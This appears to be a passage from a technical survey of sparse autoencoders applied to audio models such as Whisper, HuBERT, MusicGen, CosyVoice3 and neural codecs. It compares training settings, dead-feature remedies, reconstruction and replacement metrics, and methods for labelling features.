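The settings differ a lot between studies. The table covers the studies of speech encoders, music generators, codecs and CosyVoice3 from earlier sections. It also includes *AR&D* (Faisal, Huy and colleagues, 2026), which trained SAEs on Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a language model that takes audio as input. The two codec studies share the title *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, so the table gives their dates.

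| Study | Model and layers | Dimension | Features | k | Rule | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues | HuBERT-base and Whisper-small, all 12 encoder layers | 768 | 6,144 | 50 | BatchTopK | Frames from 2,780 hours of speech, music and other sounds |
| Mariotte and colleagues | AST, HuBERT, WavLM and MERT, two layers each | 768 | 2,048 | 20 to 512 | TopK | Recording averages from VocalSet |
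| Singh and colleagues | MusicGen small, five layers | 1,024 | 4,096 or 32,768 | 32 or 100 | TopK | Time steps from MusicSet, about 160,000 clips |
| Singh and colleagues | MusicGen large, five layers | 2,048 | 8,192 or 65,536 | 32 or 100 | TopK | Same as above |
| Faisal and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, layers 5, 16 and 26 | Not stated | 4, 8 or 16 times the dimension | 250 | TopK | Tokens from WavCaps and IEMOCAP, about 118,000 clips |
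| Codec study, March 2026 | EnCodec, Mimi, DAC and SpeechTokenizer, after the quantiser | 128 to 1,024 | 2, 5, 10 or 20 times the dimension | 5% to 50% of the dimension | TopK | Recording averages from Vox-Profile |
| Codec study, September 2026 | The same four and Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer, after the quantiser | 128 to 1,024 | 1,280 to 10,240 | 13 to 103 | TopK | Frames from Vox-Profile |
| Koriagin and colleagues | CosyVoice3, several layers from 0 to 23 | 896 | 16,384 | 50 | BatchTopK | About 250 million tokens from Emilia |

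Vox-Profile combines 11 datasets of English speech with labels for accent, age and gender. WavCaps is a collection of captioned sounds, and IEMOCAP contains acted emotional dialogue.

Two more text-to-speech studies use similar settings. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) uses four times as many features as dimensions and a k of 96. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) keeps 32 of 4,096 features active.

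A high "sparsity" percentage means few active features in Mariotte and colleagues' paper but many in the March codec study. Mariotte and colleagues report the share of features that are inactive, so 95% sparsity leaves 102 of 2,048 features active. The March codec study divides k by the dimension of the activation, so 5% means 52 active features for DAC, whose vectors have 1,024 entries.

Learning rates vary by a factor of 100. Mariotte and colleagues and Lin and Xia used 10⁻³, while Faisal and colleagues and both codec studies used 10⁻⁵. How far training can move a weight also depends on the number of steps. At 10⁻⁵, the 100,000 steps in *AR&D* could move a weight by about 1 in total, which is more than enough to learn weights of a few hundredths.

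### Dead features and how to revive them

A dead feature is one that never activates on the data examined. During training, researchers can only check a limited amount of data, and that amount varies widely between studies. The voice-cloning study counts a feature as dead after 5,000 steps without activity, or about 20 million input activations at its batch size of 4,096. The emotion-control study sets the threshold at one million tokens.

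The length of this window matters for rare sounds. If a feature is active on a random fraction p of frames, the chance that it stays silent for n frames is

$$(1 - p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A feature that is active on one frame in a million has a 37% chance of never activating in a window of a million frames, and about a two in a billion chance over 20 million. Real sounds come in runs, such as 25 frames of laughter, so long gaps between activations are more common than these figures suggest. A short window will therefore make some useful but rare features look dead. The emotion-control study used a short window and still found no dead features, so an SAE with 4,096 features can keep all of them in use.

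Dead features, which are never active, tend to stay dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that their encoder weights get no gradient, so the features can't move towards a useful direction. Changes elsewhere in the SAE might reactivate them by chance, but the reconstruction loss doesn't push them to become active.

Features can die at the start of training if all activations share an offset. Suppose the offset has length 10 and the activations vary around it by at most 1. A feature whose encoder direction has length 1 and a cosine of −0.2 with the offset starts with scores between −3 and −1. Because its score is negative on every input, the feature is never active. Subtracting the offset before encoding, as the codec SAEs do with a learned vector, raises the scores to between −1 and 1.

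The most common remedy in recent work is an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. If ê is a reconstruction made only from dead features, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert (x - \hat{x}) - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

where α sets the weight of the second term. In the two-dimensional example, the first activation left an error of (0.1, 0). If feature 1 were dead, the auxiliary loss would train it on exactly that error, which lies along its direction. It could then become strong enough to pass the sparsity rule on activations with a larger first coordinate. The voice-cloning study and Koriagin and colleagues both use such a loss. A similar method called ghost gradients also computes a reconstruction from the dead features and passes gradients back through it.

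Resampling replaces dead features. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), which studies a model of medical records, checks every 500 steps for features that have been inactive for 1,000 steps and reinitializes them from the inputs with the highest loss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar method on a language model but stops resampling when more than 80% of the features are dead. In audio, the frames with the highest loss could contain clicks or come from damaged recordings, so it would make sense to listen to some of them before using them to reinitialize features.

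Neither remedy guarantees a useful feature. The auxiliary loss rewards dead features for reconstructing any leftover error, including noise. Aparin and colleagues used no auxiliary loss, so their results show how many features remain active without it.

### Choosing k and the expansion factor

A larger k lowers the reconstruction error, because each sum can use more directions, but it leaves more features to interpret for every frame. It helps to compare k with the activation's dimension, d, because any vector with d entries can be written exactly as a weighted sum of d linearly independent directions. As k approaches d, sparsity therefore hardly restricts the solution. In *AudioSAE*, k is 6.5% of the dimension, and in the CosyVoice3 study it is 5.6%. At the least sparse settings, k is 50% of the dimension in the March codec study and 67% in the study by Mariotte and colleagues.

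The March codec study varied both k and the expansion factor, and measured how well a classifier could tell American from British accents using only the SAE features. For EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 16 to 20 points lower than with the original vectors when k was 7, and 7 to 12 points lower when k was 13. Increasing the number of features from 2 to 20 times the number of dimensions did not steadily improve the score at either k, so k mattered more than dictionary size for this codec and task.

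The September 2026 codec study fixed the expansion factor at 10 and k at 10% of the dimension because the earlier results had "largely" converged around those values. That doesn't fit EnCodec well. With k at 10%, EnCodec's score was 12.3 points below the original at an expansion factor of 10, but 6.9 points below at a factor of 20.

Aparin and colleagues ran a larger sweep on their speech encoders, with expansion factors of 8 and 32 and k set to 25, 50, 75, 100 or 200. The wider dictionary made little difference to the reconstruction error. For HuBERT, the narrower one had lower error when k was small.

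In the sweep, the 32-fold dictionary had a smaller share of live features than the 8-fold one, but more of them in total. There were always at least 1,536 live features, twice the activation dimension. This lower limit is loose, at 25% of the smaller dictionary and only 6% of the larger one, but it separates these models from EnCodec, where the number of live features only about matched the dimension. How many features stayed live was only weakly related to reconstruction error. Aparin and colleagues chose the 8-fold dictionary with k = 50 because a 32-fold one needs about 37.8 million parameters per layer and leaves more features unused.

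Sparser SAEs may also need longer training. In the weather-model study, SAEs with a lower k took much longer to revive their dead features, especially in wide dictionaries, and some never revived them all. The March codec study extended training from 200 to 500 passes over the data for its smaller dictionaries at low k, because they converged more slowly.

Faisal and colleagues also found little benefit beyond an expansion factor of 8. They scored features by how much more alike their most representative clips sounded than their least representative ones. In layer 26, the best score was 9.17 with a factor of 4, 9.31 with 8 and 9.33 with 16. This is weak evidence, because it reflects only the best of thousands of features. The same three numbers appear elsewhere in the paper as the scores of layers 5, 16 and 26 at a single expansion factor, so at least one of the two tables is probably wrong.

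MusicGen gives a different picture. Singh and colleagues counted the features that were active in between 1% and 25% of their validation tracks, and discarded the rest as too rare or too common to interpret. Added up over five layers of the large model, the counts were:

| Expansion factor | k = 32 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 716 |
| 32 | 502 | 3,286 |

Both a wider dictionary and a larger k greatly increased the total number of features. But layer 2 accounts for 2,344 of the 3,286 features in the last cell, and in layer 36 the wide dictionary yielded 135 features with k = 32 and 131 with k = 100. The small model produced at most 59 features in any layer.

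The MusicGen counts are consistent with the *AudioSAE* sweep, because a wider dictionary can contain more features of moderate frequency without lowering the reconstruction error. For a speech encoder like HuBERT-base or Whisper-small, a dictionary 8 times the encoder's dimension with k = 50 is a sensible starting point. A team looking for as many distinct musical concepts as possible has more reason to try 32 times the dimension with k = 100, as long as it checks how many of the extra features are alive.

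## Measuring what the reconstruction keeps and loses

An SAE only approximates each activation, and its features can't describe what the approximation leaves out. Researchers usually start by measuring the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. A small difference doesn't guarantee that the audio model still works when the reconstruction replaces the activation, or that a particular piece of information survives, so some studies test these directly.

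### Squared error and explained variance

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared reconstruction error that training minimises, averaged over many activations. Some software also divides by the number of entries in each activation, which makes the result 768 times smaller for HuBERT-base. MSE also depends on the size of the activations, which is a more serious problem. If every activation and reconstruction is multiplied by ten, the MSE rises by a factor of 100, although the SAE is no worse. For this reason, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image model, relies mainly on explained variance.

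Explained variance is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the error with how much the activations vary around their average, x̄:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that returns the average activation every time has an FVU of 1. Here is a small example with four activations:

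| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (10, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1 |
| (10, −1) | (10, −0.5) | 0.25 | 1 |
| (11, 0) | (10.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| (9, 0) | (9.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |

The average is (10, 0) and the FVU is 1/4, so the SAE explains 75% of the variance. But "normalised error" can also mean the error divided by the total squared length of the activations, which is 404 here. That gives 0.25%, about a hundredth of the FVU. The difference comes from the offset of 10 that all four activations share. An SAE that always returned (10, 0) would have an error of only 1% by this measure, although it would lose every difference between the activations.

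The other basic measure is L0, the number of features active for a single activation, usually averaged over a dataset. In TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, k controls L0.

### The error-sparsity curve

An SAE can easily get a low error by using many features, so researchers plot error against L0. Each trained SAE is one point, and it lies on the Pareto frontier if no other SAE in the comparison has a lower error without using more features.

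Aparin and colleagues show this curve for layer 12 of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small, using the sweep described earlier. The error falls as k rises, and the curves for the two dictionary sizes lie close together, which supports the team's choice of an expansion factor of 8. The choice of k = 50 is more a matter of judgement, because a lower k increases the error but leaves fewer feature values to interpret. At 50 frames per second, k = 50 leaves 2,500 values per second of audio, and k = 200 leaves 10,000. How much extra error is acceptable depends on how the researchers want to use the features.

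In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, Mariotte and colleagues also found that the error generally grew as the codes became sparser. The exception was WavLM, whose error was lowest at 85% sparsity (307 active features), even though they also tried 512 active features. The best sum of up to 512 directions can't be worse than the best sum of up to 307. The encoder may have failed to find the better sums, or the less sparse SAE may have overfitted, since it has about 3.1 million weights and was trained on only one vector per recording.

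### Why errors from different papers aren't comparable

Aparin and colleagues scale activations to a length of 1 before training, so an error of 0.1 means a tenth of an activation's squared length. Mariotte and colleagues describe no such scaling. Their mean squared error for AST, the model that reads spectrogram patches, is about ten times as high as for the three models that take a waveform. They suggest that this difference is partly due to how each model encodes audio.

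The size of the activations could explain the gap just as well. If the standard deviation of AST's activations is √10 (about 3.2) times that of HuBERT's, the same explained variance gives ten times the MSE. The paper doesn't report activation variance, so we can't tell from its results which explanation is right. I lean towards scale, because AST's sparse codes kept their accuracy on singing techniques even with about 100 active features. Anyone with the activations could check by dividing each model's MSE by the variance of its activations.

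Explained variance removes the effect of scale, but the numbers still depend on the model, the data and L0. The aircraft study reached 99.78%, while Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a worse dictionary, since a large language model's activations may be harder to summarise. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* reports a normalised MSE of 0.129 on centred activations of length 1, with 32 active features. If that is the error per activation, the SAE explains roughly 87% of the variance. The paper presents this as evidence that most of the "semantic variance" survives, but the measure doesn't separate meaning from microphone noise.

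Comparisons within one study are safer. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance across the layers of CosyVoice3, with k fixed at 50. It was 97% to 99% in layers 0 to 8 and fell to 82% by layer 20. They also computed it separately for text and speech positions, each relative to its own average. With a shared average, the SAE would score higher just for distinguishing text from speech.

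At layer 20, text positions scored 8 points higher than speech positions. Speech made up most of the training tokens, so a shortage of speech data does not explain the gap. Speech at that layer seems to need more than 50 features per token. The paper's most detailed results come from this layer, which has the least faithful reconstructions. Explained variance recovers to 94.5% at layer 23, but the sequences examined there were mostly text.

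"Sparsity" percentages cause a similar problem because they depend on the size of the dictionary. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* reports ratios for dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features. Converting some published percentages into numbers of active features gives:

| Inactive features | Active out of 2,048 | Active out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 512 | 4,096 |
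| 95% | 102 | 819 |
| 99% | 20 | 164 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 16 |

By this measure, *AudioSAE* has a sparsity of 99.2%, higher than the 99% of Mariotte and colleagues' sparsest setting, yet it uses 50 active features instead of 20. The percentages also don't account for the dimension of the activation. For EnCodec, the highest sparsity in the audio-latents study is 95%. Even with the smallest dictionary, that leaves 102 active features to describe a vector with only 128 entries, which is hardly sparse.

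### Running the model on the reconstruction

Squared error weights all directions equally, but the later layers of a model don't. In the toy example from the first section, the SAE left an error of (0.1, 0). This error has no effect if the next layer uses only the second coordinate, but if it uses only the first, the SAE has removed all the information that layer uses.

A replacement test measures this effect. Researchers score the model on a test set, then score it again with the activations at one layer replaced by their reconstructions, which the later layers then process, and compare the two scores. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes this procedure for language models and uses the increase in next-token prediction loss as the score. For a speech recogniser, the natural score is WER.

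When Aparin and colleagues inserted their SAE at the last encoder layer of Whisper-small, WER on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings of read English rose from 5.1% to 5.2%, or one more error per thousand words. Whisper's decoder gets its information about the audio from this layer, so for clean English speech the 50 features per frame keep nearly everything needed for transcription.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* repeated the test with SAEs from the same collection at other layers too. Besides the FLEURS results given earlier, it reports these error rates, averaged over layers:

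| Test set | Whisper-small | With SAE | Whisper large-v3 | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 3.50% | 3.67% | 2.11% | 6.55% |
| LibriSpeech, other | 10.28% | 8.94% | 4.02% | 10.06% |
| AISHELL-1 (Chinese, character error rate) | 26.98% | 36.04% | 10.54% | 21.05% |

The two papers report different baseline error rates for the same model on the same recordings, 5.1% and 3.50%. The audio was probably decoded or the transcripts normalised differently, so only the change from baseline within each paper is meaningful.

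For Whisper-small, the result on clean recordings agrees with *AudioSAE*, but on the harder "other" recordings the reconstruction lowered WER by 1.34 points. The paper attributes this model's improvements on English to steering and suggests that steering suppresses directions prone to hallucination. But this test used no steering, so replacing the activations is enough to produce such an improvement. One possible reason is that Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase in a loop. Each repeated word counts as an insertion, so breaking a few loops could noticeably lower WER.

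A lower WER also isn't evidence of a faithful reconstruction, because if the SAE preserved everything, Whisper would make the same mistakes as before. Two runs could both have a WER of 5% and get different words wrong. A stricter test would use the original model's transcript as the reference, so that any change to the transcript counts as an error.

For large-v3, average WER on the clean recordings tripled, but the layers differed widely. The same paper reports WER of only 2.27% at layer 26 and 2.38% at layer 32 with steering added to the reconstruction. Unless steering happened to repair the damage, the reconstructions at these two layers are good. If the average covers all 32 encoder layers, the other 30 must average about 6.8%. A few layers with very poor reconstructions could account for this, since WER can exceed 100%. These SAEs are therefore worth testing at the particular layer before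 use.

The hallucination study measures how often Whisper's built-in filters accept clips without speech as speech. Reconstruction barely changed this rate for Whisper-small (from 72.63% to 72.61%), but for large-v3 it lowered the rate from 86.88% to 78.73% without any steering. A steering experiment on large-v3 therefore needs the unsteered reconstruction as its baseline. Otherwise, the measured effect of steering will include changes caused by reconstruction error.

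### Replacement tests in codecs and generators

In a codec, the reconstruction can go straight to the decoder, which produces a waveform people can listen to. The September 2026 instalment of *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* does this for five codecs. Wang and colleagues transcribe the resulting speech to calculate its word error rate (WER) and use another model to predict how good it sounds. They plot these scores as a baseline for steering.

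A codec loses information even without an SAE, so the fair baseline for an SAE is the codec's own output rather than the original recording. Wang and colleagues' classifier estimated the average age of young adults at 27.8 years from the original recordings and at 36.7 years after EnCodec compressed and rebuilt them. Anyone who compared an SAE's output with the originals would wrongly attribute this roughly nine-year increase to the SAE.

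Replacement tests are harder to score for models that generate one token at a time. A small reconstruction error can change one token, which becomes part of the input for the next step, so the outputs with and without the reconstruction can become very different even if both are good. Researchers can avoid this by feeding the model a fixed recording and measuring how well it predicts each next token, as Dunefsky and colleagues do with text. Researchers can also compare average quality over many generated samples.

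I know of no published score of this kind for MusicGen or CosyVoice3 with an unsteered reconstruction. This matters more for CosyVoice3 because Koriagin and colleagues steer it by replacing the activation with the SAE's output at every speech position. At layer 20, that output lacks about 18% of the variance even before they change any feature. They could keep the missing part by adding the original error, x − x̂, back to the steered reconstruction. Singh and colleagues avoid this loss in MusicGen by adding a feature's direction to the original activation.

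### Testing for particular information

A model's activations may carry information that transcription doesn't need, such as the speaker's mood. To see whether the SAE keeps this information, researchers train one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions, then compare the probes' accuracy.

The second probe can use either the feature values or the reconstruction, and the reconstruction is the stricter test. Since the decoder is linear, any linear probe with weights w on the reconstruction has an exact equivalent on the features:

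$$w \cdot \hat{x} = (W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} w) \cdot f(x) + w \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The reverse doesn't hold. Features can contain distinctions that disappear when the decoder adds their directions together.

When Mariotte and colleagues probed the features for singing techniques, accuracy stayed close to that of the original activations until the codes became very sparse. For AST, it was stable up to 95% sparsity (102 active features) and dropped sharply at 99% (20 features). Sparse codes can do much worse: in the March 2026 codec study, accent classifiers lost up to 20 points on EnCodec.

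Aparin and colleagues probed SAE reconstructions of HuBERT and Whisper activations for gender, background noise, accent and emotion. Accuracy was no lower than with the original activations, and for emotion it was sometimes higher. Since a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from, the SAE probably raised accuracy by removing variation that had interfered with classification.

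In CosyVoice3, squared error poorly predicted how well probes worked on SAE features compared with the original activations. Koriagin and colleagues trained probes to separate laughter from neutral speech and scored them by AUC, the chance that a random laughter clip gets a higher score than a random neutral one. At layer 4, where the SAE explained about 99% of the variance, AUC fell from 0.980 on the activations to 0.948 on the features. At layer 20, where the SAE explained 82%, AUC was 1.000 on both. Laughter may account for little of the variance at layer 4, so an SAE can lose some of it with almost no increase in squared error.

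The probe may have relied on differences in recording conditions to reach its perfect score, though, because the laughter clips and the neutral speech came from different datasets. The task is also too easy to reveal small losses.

In the audio-latents study, probes on SAE features sorted sounds into 20 timbre classes with 17% to 46% accuracy. Low accuracy is hard to interpret without a probe on the original activations, because the SAE may have lost the information or the codec may never have represented it in a linearly readable form.

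### Informativeness and completeness

Mariotte and colleagues also tested how their features represent acoustic properties. They computed 88 descriptors, including pitch, loudness and formants, for each of 400 test recordings. For each descriptor, they fitted a Lasso regression, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

*Informativeness* is how well the regression predicts the descriptor. They measure it with R², which has the same form as explained variance. If y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average,

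$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

*Completeness* is how few dimensions the prediction needs. Mariotte and colleagues follow a framework called DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Its usual formula first converts the regression's weights into shares p_j that add up to 1. With N dimensions,

$$C = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log_N p_j$$

C is 1 if one feature has all the weight, and 1 − log m / log N if m features share it equally. In a dictionary of N = 2,048 features, C is 0.61 for m = 20 and 0.39 for m = 102.

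The team averaged the scores of the ten best descriptors on each measure. Sparse codes did not improve informativeness, which stayed near the level of the original activations and fell only at very high sparsity. Completeness was higher for the sparse codes than for the original activations, and rose further as the codes became sparser. Descriptors whose values varied less predictably had lower completeness.

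Some of this gain in completeness follows from the code's sparsity and size. Mariotte and colleagues point out that if a code with fewer active features is equally informative, each feature has to carry more of the information. The usual completeness formula also gives larger spaces higher scores. A property spread evenly over 300 dimensions scores 0.14 in the original 768-dimensional activation and 0.25 in a dictionary of 2,048 features. The informativeness scores may also be too high, because the team fitted the regressions on the 400 test recordings, which are fewer than the features.

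Completeness can also be high when one feature represents several properties. A single feature that follows both pitch and loudness could give both a completeness of 1. The "disentanglement" score in DCI measures whether each feature represents only one property, but the paper reports only completeness and informativeness.

### Why a low error doesn't make features interpretable

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without making them easier to interpret. For example, it could have two features for every neuron, one for positive values and one for negative ones. For Whisper-small, that makes 1,536 features, at most 768 of which are active at once. The reconstruction error is zero, but the features are as hard to interpret as the neurons.

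Requiring sparsity rules out this solution but not every bad one. For example, if the activations from an hour of Whisper audio are each scaled to length 1, a dictionary could give each of the 180,000 frames its own feature, whose direction is that frame's activation. With k = 1, every frame scores highest on its own feature, and the error is zero again. This dictionary is as sparse as possible, but it has only memorised the recording. Its error would be higher on new audio, so researchers should always measure errors on held-out data.

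Held-out data doesn't help when two properties always occur together. If every harpsichord recording in a corpus is also baroque music, a single feature for both reconstructs as well as two separate ones and keeps fewer features active. Training therefore doesn't push the SAE to separate the instrument from the style.

The metrics are still useful for choosing between SAEs. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a lower training loss tended to have more interpretable features, but they call the loss only a proxy. Aparin and colleagues cite a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs for language models, in which a better balance of error and sparsity didn't always lead to better results on practical tasks.

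Dunefsky and colleagues judged interpretability separately. They shuffled together 50 random features from an SAE on the language model Pythia-410M and 50 from a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates an MLP layer. They then looked at the text that activated each feature most, without knowing which network the feature came from. They found a clear pattern in 38 of the SAE's features and a possible one in 8 more.

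## Working out what a feature responds to

Training an SAE produces numbered features without labels. To label one, researchers have to find out which sounds activate it, and a single 20-millisecond frame is too short to judge by ear. Playing whole clips solves that problem but takes a lot of time. Singh and colleagues estimate that if 1% of a dictionary's 65,536 features are active, about 655 need labels. Listening to ten 10-second clips for each feature would take 18.2 hours for one SAE, not counting time to decide on labels. At the same rate, the 4,697 features they kept across all their MusicGen SAEs would take about 130 hours.

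### Listening to the strongest examples

The simplest method is to run a collection of recordings through the model and the SAE, rank them by how strongly they activate one feature, and listen to the top few. Whatever they have in common becomes the label. *AudioSAE* (Aparin et al.) uses 1,000 samples from LibriTTS (audiobooks), two datasets of expressive speech, and two of everyday sounds. The choice of collection limits the possible labels. This one includes no dedicated music dataset, so the top recordings for a musical-style feature would be only the closest matches available.

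Singh and colleagues use the ten clips that activate a feature most strongly, because the single strongest clip may be unusual and a longer list would include clips that barely activate the feature. Ten clips can still mislead, because an SAE feature can respond most strongly to one sound and more weakly to others, as the neurons Reid studied in Whisper Tiny did. If a feature is active in 1,000 clips, the top ten are 1% of them.

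### Searching labelled recordings

If a dataset already has labels, a program can do the search. Aparin and colleagues start with a label such as "whisper" and collect every feature that activates on samples with that label. For each feature, they try thresholds in steps of 0.1 between its lowest and highest values, and count every sample above the threshold as a predicted whisper. They accept the feature if its F1 score exceeds 0.5 at any threshold:

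$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision is the share of the samples a feature picks out that have the label. Recall is the share of all samples with the label that the feature picks out. Feature 6106 in layer 4 of HuBERT reached an F1 of 0.6 for whispering. If its precision and recall are equal, four in ten of the samples it picks out aren't whispered, and it misses four in ten whispered samples.

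An F1 of 0.5 means less when the label is common. A feature that is active on every sample has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the label's share of the data, so its F1 is above 0.5 for any label that covers more than a third of the samples, as "speech" easily could.

When a label is rare, a feature can score well by chance. Suppose that only two of 1,000 samples contain a sneeze. If one of those two is the sample that activates a feature most strongly, a threshold that selects only that sample gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. If the strongest samples of 6,144 features were spread evenly over the collection, about 12 features would reach that score by chance. Researchers can catch these chance matches by testing the chosen feature and threshold on new recordings. They can catch scores that are high only because a label is common by comparing each score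 with that of an always-active feature.

### Averaging spectrograms

Averaging spectrograms needs no labels. Aparin and colleagues take the clips that activate a feature most, cut one-second windows of the mel-spectrogram around the active frames, and average them cell by cell. They used this to look for features that mark where speech begins or ends. The averaged spectrogram should have most of its energy to the right of the centre for a feature that marks the beginning of speech, and to the left for one that marks the end. Features 3249 and 3081 in layer 11 of HuBERT showed these patterns.

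The averages don't show exactly what the two features detect. The paper's main text describes them as detecting the boundaries of speech, but its appendix says the experiment looked for the beginnings and endings of words. Testing the features on a long sentence spoken without pauses could settle the question, because a feature for word beginnings should activate many times and one for the beginning of speech only once.

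Averaging also blurs any pattern that varies in pitch or timing. If ten bird calls each put an energy of 10 into a different frequency band, their average has an energy of 1 in each of the ten bands and looks like faint noise. If a feature responds to two different sounds, the average is a mixture that may resemble neither.

### Matching features to phonemes

For speech with a transcript, software called a forced aligner can estimate when each phoneme starts and stops. Aparin and colleagues aligned 1,000 LibriTTS recordings this way. They labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme made up more than half of the frames on which the feature was active.

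Suppose that a feature is active on 1,000 frames, of which 450 contain the vowel in "seat", 350 the vowel in "sit" and 200 other sounds. The rule gives it no label, although the two vowels are similar and a phonetician could easily describe what they share. Conversely, a feature that is active only when one particular speaker says "s" gets the label "s", which is too broad. The team reports accuracies of 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT for these labels, but it counts a frame as correct if any active feature has the right label, so these figures don't show how reliable a single label is.

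### Captioning the active audio

Aparin and colleagues also automated the listening itself, in four steps:

1. Keep every frame on which the feature's value is above 0.1.
2. Join these frames together and cut the result into two-second pieces.
3. Have an audio captioning model describe each piece.
4. Have GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, combine the descriptions into one label.

Using a captioning model produced labels that the datasets' own annotations lacked, such as "ringing alarms", "high-pitched beeping" and "birds chirping". It worked badly for speech. For example, a feature that activated on the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". The team attributes this to the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and general sounds and so missed phonetic detail.

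Joining the frames makes the audio harder to caption. If each "ba" lasts ten frames, a two-second piece contains ten of them in a row, possibly from different speakers, with no words around them. According to the paper, the captioner may wrongly describe such a piece as a conversation when the feature responds to the vowel "A".

The threshold of 0.1, which the team chose by trial, is another weakness because the features differ a lot in scale. In layers 6 and 7, a group of Whisper's music features had average non-zero values of about 3 to 6, while HuBERT's specialised features had values of about 0.4 to 1. The threshold is therefore only 2% to 3% of a typical value for the first group, but 10% to 25% for the second. Weak activations also count as much as strong ones, because the captioner receives only the sound. Most of the test audio was speech, so weak responses to speech could easily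 fill the pieces and hide a rarer sound that the feature responds to strongly. Speech labels were the most common for both models, which may reflect the test audio more than the features.

### Labelling without captions

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* argues that audio models can't yet describe features as reliably as language models do for text. Its alternative is to measure the sound. The team computed pitch, loudness and spectral centroid (the average frequency weighted by energy, which roughly tracks how bright a sound is), sorted the values into bins, and trained a linear classifier to predict the bin from the features. Feature j contributes

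$$c_{j \to k} = W_{kj}\, f_j$$

to the score for bin k, where W holds the classifier's weights. A feature with a large weight for the bin "C5" is a candidate for that note. This avoids vague captions but covers only the properties that somebody chose to measure. The weights can also mislead when two features are usually active together, because the classifier can divide the credit between them in many ways.

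Features are easier to identify in models that match audio with text. CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) trains an audio network and a text network to give a sound and its description similar vectors. If an SAE takes these audio vectors as input, researchers can compute the text vector for a phrase such as "electric guitar" and choose the feature whose decoder direction is closest to it.

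Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut on music in *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* and found that it often chose features that weren't active on matching recordings. Classifiers limited to the chosen features had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The team got 0.65 to 0.80 by searching for a small group of features that together reconstruct the phrase's vector while staying close to the vectors of real audio. A concept can therefore be spread over several features, and a search for a single feature may fail even though the SAE has kept the information. Neither method works directly on Whisper, HuBERT or MusicGen, because their activations don't share a space with text vectors.

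### The MusicGen labelling pipeline

Singh and colleagues label only features that are active in 1% to 25% of validation tracks. They count a feature as active in a track if it is active for at least one time step.

That makes the upper limit stricter than it looks. A ten-second clip has 500 time steps. By the same calculation as for dead features, a feature that is active on a random 0.058% of time steps appears in 25% of such clips. With 100 of 65,536 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 0.15% of time steps and would appear in 53% of clips. Real activations come in runs, so the true figure is lower, but the filter still favours features whose activity is concentrated in a few tracks. A clear feature for drums might fail the filter because drums are common in the corpus.

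The surviving features are labeled in two ways. The first gives Gemini Flash 1.5, a Google model that accepts audio, a feature's top ten clips joined together. Gemini returns several concepts with confidence scores and descriptions, along with an overall name. The second uses six classifiers from Essentia, an open-source music analysis library, to suggest up to 18 tags for genre, mood, instruments and general properties. These tags come from fixed lists, so they can't describe a pattern that nobody has named, though Gemini's descriptions might.

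To judge the labels, the team uses the CLAP score, the cosine similarity between the vector for the audio, a, and the vector for the label, t:

$$\mathrm{CLAP\ score} = \frac{a \cdot t}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}$$

Essentia's tags scored higher overall, but the two distributions overlapped considerably. The comparison uses the highest score for each feature, which may favour a method that offers 18 candidates.

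The team also asked 80 people to choose labels for features. For each of ten features, participants heard three clips, chose the best of five labels, and rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that it described what the clips had in common. They could also write their own label. Half saw labels from Gemini and half saw labels from Essentia.

| Labels from | Participants | Features | Average confidence | Share of high ratings |
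|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentia | 40 | 400 | 3.96 of 5 | 71% |
| Gemini | 40 | 400 | 3.19 of 5 | 47% |

The paper defines a high rating as "above 4", which on a five-point scale would mean only 5. The other 29% of Essentia's ratings would then have to average just 1.4, so the 71% counted as high probably includes ratings of 4.

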